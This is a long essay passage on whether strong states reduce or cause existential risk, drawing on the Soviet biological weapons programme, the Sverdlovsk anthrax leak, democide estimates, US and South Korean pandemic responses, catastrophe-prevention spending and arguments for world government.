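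### The arsenals outside the system

The IAEA has never controlled the weapons of the five recognized nuclear states. These states allow inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for their disarmament. The nine nuclear states have about 12,000 warheads, and Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of them.

Those two arsenals are the most plausible way nuclear weapons could cause an existential catastrophe. A large war between the countries that hold them could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. A new nuclear state with ten bombs could do terrible damage, but not on that scale unless it drew in the larger powers. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons removes some ways for such a war to start but does not shrink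 the arsenals that would be used to fight it.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from a peak of around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's arsenals, with no world authority involved. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, could not run beyond February 2026.

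Under the Baruch Plan, no nation would ultimately have been legally allowed to own a nuclear weapon. Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it required so little of those that already had nuclear weapons. By contrast, the ban on biological weapons that governments agreed to in 1972 applied to the great powers too, but it provided no inspectors to check compliance.

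## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the state as a source of danger

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who has joined. By then Soviet leaders had decided to expand their secret programme, and they kept it going for nearly two decades.

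Bostrom and Huemer want a strong state mainly to stop small groups from causing mass destruction. In the Soviet case, the state itself was building the weapons, and nobody could stop it.

### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, then proposed a treaty on them alone, although diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, the Soviet Union objected until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States.

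The treaty had no inspectors, so a member that suspected another of cheating could at most complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been hard anyway. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and check the amount against a plant's records, but this doesn't work for microbes, because they multiply. A vaccine factory also has legitimate uses for much of the equipment that a weapons factory needs.

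Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates the decision to expand the programme to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, but its leaders now wanted to exploit genetic engineering. Their generals believed the United States was ahead in the arms race, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. Soviet leaders also doubted that Nixon had really ended the American biological weapons programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial.

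The Americans had encouraged this suspicion with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that they had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians of the subject who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

Rivalry was one motive for the programme, and research funding may have been another. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, apparently concluded that only the military would pay for it to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had the most influence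 in winning political support. Several added that he had no personal interest in weapons research.

### Biopreparat and the evidence for its size

In 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that did much of the secret work. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme included five military facilities, as well as nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover, some in Biopreparat and others under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

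Common estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. These estimates rely heavily on accounts from former employees, above all Kanatjan Alibekov, its second most senior scientist, who moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. The totals also overstate the number of weapons scientists, because Biopreparat made real medicines and many of its staff did ordinary work.

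Nobody can check the figures against official records because, according to Zilinskas, every Soviet document from the time about the offensive programme remains classified. He adds that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how leaders made the main decisions. The existence of a very large programme is well established because many people described it independently and Russia's president later admitted it. Its exact size and the plans for using the weapons are much less certain.

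### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned residents about it, and officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military told nobody what had happened, not even local health authorities who might have saved more lives.

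News of the outbreak reached the West early in 1980. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was sceptical. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, his doubts grew after an American professor who had been living there reported seeing nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to defend the meat explanation. Meselson and several colleagues heard them and found the case plausible but wanted more evidence.

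After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak during visits in 1992 and 1993 (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to pay compensation. Later tissue examination did not support an anthrax diagnosis in three of these people, but the pathologists had also recorded one unidentified victim, which leaves 66 known deaths. The researchers held no interviews inside the military compound, so the true number could be higher.

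They then worked out where the patients had been during the day. Of the 66 they could place, including some survivors, 60 had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not have caused cases to line up with the wind. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the bacteria had escaped from the laboratory that Monday, though they could not establish what the staff had been doing or what went wrong.

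### The admission and the return of denial

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed a programme far larger than Western governments had suspected. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about it, and in January 1991 their experts visited several sites.

In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk deaths. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In 1992 he also acknowledged that the country had broken the convention, and he ordered the offensive work to stop.

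A few months after the admission, the chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee doubted that the laboratory was to blame, and under Vladimir Putin senior officials went back to claiming that the programme had been purely defensive. Zilinskas thinks that Russia may start a new programme. Russia's military biological institutes are still closed to outsiders, so there is not enough public evidence to settle the matter.

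### What the state had that a private group did not

By comparison, Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that Bostrom cites, was rich and had trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. In March 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Police raided its buildings two days later.

The Soviet government could pay thousands of specialists for decades and make their careers depend on obedience. Even a librarian in a scientific institute might need the approval of a local party committee. Under Stalin, the secret police had arrested microbiologists and made them work as prisoners. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the police force that might have investigated a private laboratory took away the evidence, and no Soviet court or newspaper could challenge it.

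State strength alone does not explain this, since the United States and Britain were also strong states and both gave up their programmes. Most of the documents behind Nixon's decision are now public, whereas Russia still hides its own records. This contrast fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that a strong state is safer when society can restrain it, although the American deception campaign shows that an open society can also keep dangerous secrets.

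State laboratories can also arm the lone attackers whom Huemer fears. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the government gave the attacker his training, equipment and material.

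### Verification talks in 2026

The convention now has 189 members but still no inspectors. Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have created an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2022 the members set up a working group to take up verification again, along with other issues.

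CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the group's negotiations in Geneva that August. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Most delegations supported the general direction, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the session. Inspections are further off than that figure suggests, because on verification the delegates were mostly settling what a future working group might discuss. Transfers of biological technology also remained "deeply contested", according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), because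 some countries want easier access to the technology and others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

The working group scheduled its last five days of negotiation for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

CBW Events argues that the convention deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. It probably helped, since governments that keep such weapons now have to hide them. But generals also had little use for weapons that act slowly and might infect their own side, and nobody knows how much of the restraint came from the convention.

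### How many people governments have killed

The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak killed fewer people than many industrial accidents. People who see the state itself as the main danger rely much more on famines, purges and genocides as evidence.

*Death by Government* (1994), by the political scientist R. J. Rummel, gives the best-known estimate of how many people governments have murdered. Rummel coined the word "democide" for the murder of people by their own or another government, including deaths from deliberate starvation and forced labour but not deaths in battle. His total for 1900 to 1987 was 169 million, several times the number of soldiers killed in war. He attributed about 62 million of these deaths to the Soviet Union, 35 million to Communist China and 21 million to Nazi Germany, together 70% of the total.

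Rummel took his figures from thousands of published estimates and did no archival research. He sorted the estimates by government and event, set a low and a high figure for each, and chose a number in between. This method works badly when most of the estimates share a bias. Many of his Soviet figures came from émigrés and Cold War writers who had no access to records. He blamed Stalin for about 43 million deaths. But in 2011, after archives had opened, the historian Timothy Snyder counted about six million people whom Stalin's government deliberately killed, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

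Famine causes the largest disagreements. Estimates of deaths in China's famine of 1959–61 run from about 15 million to more than 45 million. Rummel at first left it out of his total because he thought Mao had not intended it. In 2005 he changed his mind and added 38 million deaths. He also raised his figure for European colonial rule by 50 million, which brought his total for the century to 262 million. Most of the change in the Chinese figure came from a different view of what Mao knew, not from a new mass grave or census.

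*The Black Book of Communism* (1997) caused a similar dispute. Its editor, Stéphane Courtois, put the worldwide death toll of communist governments at close to 100 million. Two of the main contributors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, publicly objected that he was straining to reach that number. Courtois attributed 20 million deaths to the Soviet Union, and Werth about 15 million.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* puts the combined toll of Communist China and the Soviet Union at probably more than 100 million. That is close to Rummel's original figure. It is well above what Snyder's count for Stalin would suggest, unless the total includes nearly everyone who died in the Chinese famine, at the higher estimates. The essay also cites the Thirty Years War, putting the deaths at nearly half the population of the Holy Roman Empire. Many historians prefer a lower figure, and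 the war is an awkward example because the empire was too weak to control its own princes or foreign armies.

Even the low estimates show that governments murdered tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. No private organization has come close.

### Whether states make violent death less likely

These totals do not show that people would be safer without states. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker compared violent deaths in societies with and without states. War killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year across 27 stateless societies studied by anthropologists and historians. He put the rate for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 60, including deaths from genocides and man-made famines. He also listed 21 prehistoric burial sites, where an average of 15% of the skeletons showed signs of violent death.

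Rummel's estimates are compatible with Pinker's. About 2.75 billion people were alive in an average year between 1900 and 1987, so 169 million murders come to roughly 70 per 100,000 people a year. Adding about 35 million battle deaths raises the rate to about 85, which is still a sixth of Pinker's average for stateless societies.

That average is the weak point. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued in 2013 that Pinker's prehistoric sites were unusually violent and that the list counted some of them twice. Many of the stateless peoples in the other sample were fighting while colonial powers were taking their land or selling them weapons, so their death rates may be poor evidence about life before states existed. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt (2017) found that larger populations generally lose a smaller share of their people in war, so population size, rather than government, could explain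 much of the difference.

Homicide records give better evidence, at least for Europe. The criminologist Manuel Eisner used court and coroners' records to estimate that killings in western Europe fell from between 20 and 40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one by the mid-twentieth century. The early rates are uncertain because they rely on rough population figures. Royal courts grew stronger over the same period and probably contributed to the decline, although trade, literacy and norms of self-restraint also grew.

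For existential risk, however, the average matters less than the worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stateless world loses 500 people per 100,000 to violence every year. A world of states loses only ten in a normal year, but once every 200 years a war or massacre kills 20% of humanity. Its long-run average is 110 per 100,000 a year, so people are much safer there than in the stateless world. But only the world of states suffers disasters above Bostrom's threshold of 15%. Pinker could therefore be right about violence even if Tabarrok is right that states are the most likely source of a global catastrophe.

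### Whether a world state would still want such weapons

Supporters of world government can reply that the Soviet programme came from rivalry. The generals were comparing themselves with the United States and China, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Even Ovchinnikov probably relied on the American threat, since the best way to frighten the Politburo into paying for biology was to warn that the Pentagon would develop biological weapons first. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concedes that some of history's worst killing arose from conflict between states.

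But Tabarrok expects a world government to want such weapons to use against its own people, and some national rulers have already used chemical weapons that way. Iraq killed up to 5,000 people with poison gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, and the Syrian government gassed rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in 2013. A world government's scientists could still win grants by promising weapons against terrorists or separatists.

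Any biological weapons programme under a world government would probably be smaller than the Soviet one. A ruler who wants to terrify one town has no use for an epidemic that might spread to the capital. The Soviet Union built its huge programme to prepare for a war against other great powers. A secure world government would have little reason to build anything like it, though one that expected a large region to break away might.

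It would also have no outsiders to expose it or put pressure on it. An émigré magazine in Frankfurt was among the first to report the Sverdlovsk deaths. Pasechnik could flee abroad, and two foreign governments then demanded answers. In Syria, UN inspectors confirmed the use of nerve gas, and the government surrendered its declared stocks under threat of American air strikes.

Losing these witnesses could cancel the benefit of ending rivalry. Suppose that rival states have a 20% chance per century of starting a catastrophic weapons programme, and that outsiders expose and stop 80% of such programmes in time. The chance per century of a programme that nobody stops is then 4%. If a world government cut the chance of a programme starting to 5%, but critics could expose and stop only 20% of such programmes, the chance of one that nobody stops would still be 4%.

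The Soviet record suggests that 80% is generous. Foreign governments did not learn the scale of the programme until 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, no member took the Sverdlovsk case to the Security Council, and capable American scientists found the official story believable. Soviet citizens also exposed part of the truth. From 1990 Sverdlovsk doctors questioned the meat story in the Russian press, and pathologists who had performed the autopsies later published their findings. A world government with a free press might have such critics from the start, but in the Soviet Union they spoke publicly only after the regime had begun to lose control, 11 years after the deaths.

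## Public spending on catastrophe prevention, tested by the 2020 pandemic

A government can also protect people from disease by paying for vaccines, laboratories and monitoring. A bigger budget is the least threatening way to enlarge the state, so it can lower net risk even if it prevents only a small part of the danger. It still carries some risk, because a laboratory that studies pathogens for defence can leak them or train an attacker, as one may have trained the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters.

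### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to car safety and pollution rules.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their odds mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the risk over the next century at 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The remaining 17% risk per century equals about 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. The average American would then have about a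 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

Their proposed programme would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of it would go to biosecurity. About $176 billion would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines and similar measures from a Biden administration plan, and $122 billion would pay for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would test waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens. They allow about $10 billion each for reducing nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance.

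To put a price on safety, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death implicitly values a statistical life at $7 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The calculation is

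benefit = cut in risk × share of people killed × population × value of a life ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Shulman and Thornley assume that the programme would cut the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill five-ninths of 330 million Americans, that reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came after ten years, reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

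The result depends heavily on the assumed cut in risk, for which there is no direct evidence. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that fit what we know, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. But the cut could also be ten times smaller than their cautious figure:

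| Cut in risk over ten years | Benefit at $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | Benefit at $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $3.23 trillion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $646 billion | $1.61 trillion |
| 0.01 percentage points | $65 billion | $161 billion |

If the programme cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it would fail the test even with the more generous values. It might still be worth doing if other countries shared the cost, because it would save an average of 500,000 lives worldwide, at $800,000 each before discounting.

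Treating the programme as a single package also hides a difference between its parts. More than 90% of the money would go to fighting pandemics, but Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics comes to only about 0.3% per decade. If the whole 0.1-point cut had to come from there, the programme would have to remove a third of that risk. (Ord's figure covers only existential catastrophes, so the risk of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people should be higher.)

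Shulman and Thornley also argue for the pandemic measures without relying on such forecasts. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, a risk of roughly 1% a year. Cutting the annual risk by a fifth, to 0.8%, would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the pandemic measures would cost. The calculation excludes any benefit from preventing anything worse than Covid-19.

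### Why they would not ask voters for more

Many people who worry about existential risk are longtermists, who place great weight on humanity's distant future. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice today could be justified if it slightly reduced the chance of extinction. A government that accepted this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care, raise taxes on consumption, pay researchers not to work on slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

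Shulman and Thornley reject such a policy because no democratic government could adopt it and keep its voters' support. They also think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and acknowledge that people might fear what longtermists would do with power without full accountability. A government that imposed these sacrifices anyway would have to stop voters from removing it, which would bring back the danger of capture.

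They argue that giving up the extreme policy would reduce safety only a little, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point. But if a detection network has already halved the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe, safer research removes only a quarter of a point.

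Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, would do little for people alive today but a great deal for the future. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. This seems a sensible limit, though they never estimate how much existential risk would remain under it.

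### Leigh's case for well-functioning government

Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian parliament, similarly argues in his book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* that private citizens underestimate how likely and severe extreme events are, so well-functioning governments must make up for this. Christopher Coyne's review for the Independent Institute quotes him as calling nuclear war, bioterrorism and greenhouse emissions "fundamentally problems of government".

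Leigh worries most about populism, the view of politics as a struggle between a pure people and a vile elite. Populists distrust experts, attack institutions, dislike international agreements and gain from division, all of which makes long-term cooperation harder. In the Lowy Institute's *What's the worst that could happen?*, he calls populism a "cross-cutting danger" and writes that the number of populist leaders in office has quintupled since 1990. He blames populists for making Covid-19 much worse, and Donald Trump for raising nuclear and climate risk by leaving the Iran deal and the Paris agreement. His remedies include better access to education, well-paid jobs in places that technology has disrupted, and electoral reforms such as compulsory voting.

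Coyne, an economist at George Mason University, objects that Leigh assumes government is the solution even though governments built the nuclear weapons. He also cites the economic historian Robert Higgs, who found that American government grew during crises and did not fully shrink back afterwards. And if voting is compulsory, people may vote for populists. Coyne would give more credit to ordinary people, such as the millions who campaigned against nuclear weapons. That example also supports Leigh, because the campaigners' main achievement was to put pressure on governments, and only governments could decide not to use the weapons.

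### How the United States blocked its own tests

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed a Covid-19 test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorized it on 4 February 2020, a day after receiving the complete application, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General.

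By 10 February, ten public laboratories had reported trouble with one component of the test, and two days later the number had risen to 26. The FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing successfully until the CDC told it on 21 February that only seven were. An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories concluded that the test's design was sound but that contamination during manufacturing had spoiled the kits. In its audit *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the CDC lacked adequate procedures for developing a test kit and had given the lead laboratory few resources.

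No other test had authorization until 29 February. *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), the Reuters investigation published in Dawn, reports that hospitals and universities had the skill to make their own tests, but the emergency declaration had subjected those tests to more scrutiny than usual. On 24 February the association of public laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. On 29 February, the day the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 death, the agency allowed qualified laboratories to start testing first and apply for authorization within 15 business days.

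This was a false block of the kind Tabarrok predicts, though the FDA's rule was not the only obstacle. Many laboratories didn't know they could apply for authorization, and most developers struggled to get virus samples to check their tests against. Nobody can say how many deaths the delay caused. But if infections double every five days, they multiply 32-fold in 25 days, and a delay that long could be disastrous with a much deadlier virus.

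Within about two months, the FDA went from blocking useful tests to letting bad ones through. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had told the agency that they would test under the relaxed policy. When it later analysed 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests, it found design or validation problems in 82 of them. The FDA had been even more lenient with antibody tests, which detect past infection, and by the end of April more than 150 were on sale without authorization. Some performed badly, and some were falsely marketed as able to diagnose Covid-19. FDA officials later admitted that its antibody test policy was flawed.

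### South Korea's faster filter

South Korea confirmed its first case on the same day as the United States, 20 January. A week later, health officials called more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's railway station and promised quick approval for a working test. The disease agency published its own testing method on 29 January so that companies could copy it, as Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, recount. All three work for the agency, so they may be inclined to present its record favourably, but the dates are easy to compare:

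| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency authorization | 4 February, for a private company's test | 4 February, for the CDC's test |
| Laboratories outside government begin testing widely | 7 February, at 47 medical institutions | After 29 February |
| Testing by mid-March | Over 290,000 people | About 60,000 tests |

South Korea had done roughly 30 times as much testing per person. Bringing in medical institutions raised its capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day, less than two weeks before a large outbreak at a church in Daegu.

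In South Korea, a company's new test had to perform at least as well as the government's own, and laboratories had to complete training and pass a proficiency check before they could use it. The country built this system after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) killed 38 people there in 2015. Using it for the first time, against the Zika virus in 2016, took about 60 days, compared with ten in 2020. The process was faster because officials had practised, which supports the case for building state capacity before an emergency. But South Korea also traced infected people through their phone locations and card payments, so its success does not clearly show that more government spending alone would be enough.

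### Operation Warp Speed

The same American government handled vaccines much better. In May 2020 it launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to develop vaccines, build factories and produce doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The programme backed several candidates at once, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *The Funding* shows that the government had committed about $13 billion to six companies by the end of 2020. The total later passed $30 billion, according to a Reuters story in Rappler.

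The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, seven months after the programme began, and Moderna's a week later. By April 2021 the government had bought 1.2 billion doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). But two of the six companies, AstraZeneca and Sanofi, never received American authorization for their Covid-19 vaccines.

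Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, calculated that they had prevented more than three million deaths in the United States by November 2022. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues estimated in 2025 that vaccines had saved about 2.5 million lives worldwide through 2024. Both estimates compare the actual pandemic with one that had no vaccines, whereas Warp Speed only made vaccines arrive sooner and in larger numbers. Warp Speed's contribution is especially hard to judge for Pfizer's vaccine, because the company took no U.S. government money for development but had an advance government order for 100 million doses.

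Warp Speed was worth its cost even if Ioannidis is right and the programme deserves credit for only a small fraction of the lives saved. At $7 million a life, spending $30 billion is justified if it saves about 4,300 people, and the programme easily exceeded that number.

The two efforts differed partly in how many suppliers they relied on. The testing plan depended on one, and the law kept others out, while Warp Speed paid six companies and needed only one or two to succeed. Most of the money paid to Sanofi was wasted, but that didn't stop Moderna from succeeding. Tabarrok's view that a mistaken subsidy usually does less damage than a mistaken ban fits 2020 very well. Leigh's account fits less well, because the administration of Trump, one of his main examples of a populist, ran the most successful programme of the American response. Much of the testing failure, meanwhile, came from experts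 following established procedures.

### Preparedness without trust

Before the pandemic, the best-known index of health security ranked the United States first in the world. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, examined whether such scores predicted how 177 countries and territories fared between January 2020 and September 2021. They estimated what each country's infection rate would have been with average altitude, income, population density and seasonal conditions. They did the same for the share of infected people who died, adjusting for age, body weight, smoking and other factors. They tested 28 features of health systems, governments and societies, one at a time, for links with the adjusted rates.

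Neither preparedness scores nor measures of health-care capacity had a meaningful association with infections or with the death rate among the infected. Countries where people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut global infections by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. Richer countries with more trust also vaccinated more of their people. But trust had no significant association with the share of infected people who died.

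The study can't show that trust caused the difference. It compares whole countries, and low trust tends to go with corruption and inequality. Some of the trust surveys also took place after the pandemic began, so some governments may have earned trust by handling it well. More than half of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

The data may also have hidden some of the benefits of preparedness. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more completely, which would make them look worse than countries that missed many of theirs. Bollyky and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting, but had to rely on a model. A 2023 analysis in BMJ Global Health, using age-adjusted excess deaths, did find that countries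 with higher preparedness scores fared better. The safest conclusion is that preparedness probably helps, but less than the scores' designers had hoped.

Populism and government effectiveness had no significant link with the outcomes either, which counts somewhat against Leigh's argument. The test was crude, since it measured populism by whether an elected leader had run a populist campaign, and its strict statistical threshold made a link harder to detect. Still, if populism had made the pandemic much worse everywhere, the test would probably have shown some sign of it.

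Many protective measures work only if people trust the government enough to cooperate. By the end of September 2021, about a quarter of Americans old enough for a Covid-19 vaccine were still unvaccinated, although the government had bought far more doses than it needed. In the inequality for net risk, distrust lowers *e*, the share of the risk that added power prevents. People might cooperate more readily against a virus that killed half of those it infected, but a government would be unwise to count on that. Spending achieves more on measures that need little public cooperation, such as wastewater monitoring or cleaner indoor air.

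### Whether the money lasts

Covid-19, which killed more than 1.2 million Americans, should have persuaded the government to pay for prevention if any disaster could. Congress never provided the $88.2 billion over five years that the Biden administration requested to prepare for future pandemics. According to Shulman and Thornley, the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included only about $2 billion in new spending, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion when it turned a larger bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that American voters don't reward preparedness spending.

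Trump's second administration then cut some of what remained. In May 2025 it cancelled Moderna's contract to develop a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Pfizer and Moderna had quickly produced vaccines of this type under Warp Speed. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. These decisions make Leigh's warning about populism look stronger than it did in 2020, although Congress had already declined to fund the larger plan when Democrats controlled both houses.

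Higgs found that crises permanently enlarge government, but US spending on catastrophe prevention doesn't fit that pattern. At the start of 2026, the United States had nothing close to the programme that Shulman and Thornley recommend, and their calculation assumes a full decade of funding. Their detection network would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. If Congress closed it after three years, it would have cost almost $50 billion and would no longer detect pandemics.

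## A world government that could not be removed

Critics worry that people might one day need to remove a world government and be unable to, whereas Congress can close a pandemic detection network after three years. Supporters tend to count a world government's permanence as an advantage, since protection that lapses after a few centuries would not secure a long future.

### The case for a world system of governance

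In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) defend the view that humanity is in a "time of perils", when extinction risk is unusually high but will fall permanently to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years, and preventing one catastrophe would add little to its expected future. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that hardly anyone explains why the risk should fall. Jebari and Adler answer that it should fall because the world will probably unite.

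They define a world system of governance as one that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, settles disputes through an authority that its members accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. A world state with a monopoly of force would qualify, and so would a union of states as closely bound as the European Union.

Most of the expected benefit comes from ending rivalry between great powers. Only they have enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone, and Jebari and Adler doubt that even a war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would cause a nuclear winter severe enough for extinction. Rivals also develop dangerous technology carelessly, as the Soviet anthrax leak shows. A united world could tax or sanction countries that refuse to cut emissions, and spend on other dangers some of the money that now goes to militaries ($2.4 trillion in 2023). It could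 also more safely build equipment that doubles as a weapon. Carl Sagan argued in the 1990s that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase extinction risk, because anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth might push one towards it.

Some of this follows from the definition. If a global institution failed to prevent wars, it would not count as a world system of governance at all. The claim that needs evidence is that such a system will appear, and for this Jebari and Adler turn to three schools of thought in international relations:

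- Realists think states care most about security. Nuclear weapons let even a small state destroy a large one, so in 1947 James Burnham concluded that the only alternatives were a world empire and the end of civilization.
- Constructivists stress ideas such as honour. Alexander Wendt argues that people want recognition as equals so badly that they sometimes risk their safety for it. Unequal recognition does not last, because the lower side rebels and the upper side gains little from the respect of people it despises. Only a world state could guarantee equality as a right, and Wendt guesses that one will exist within about 200 years.
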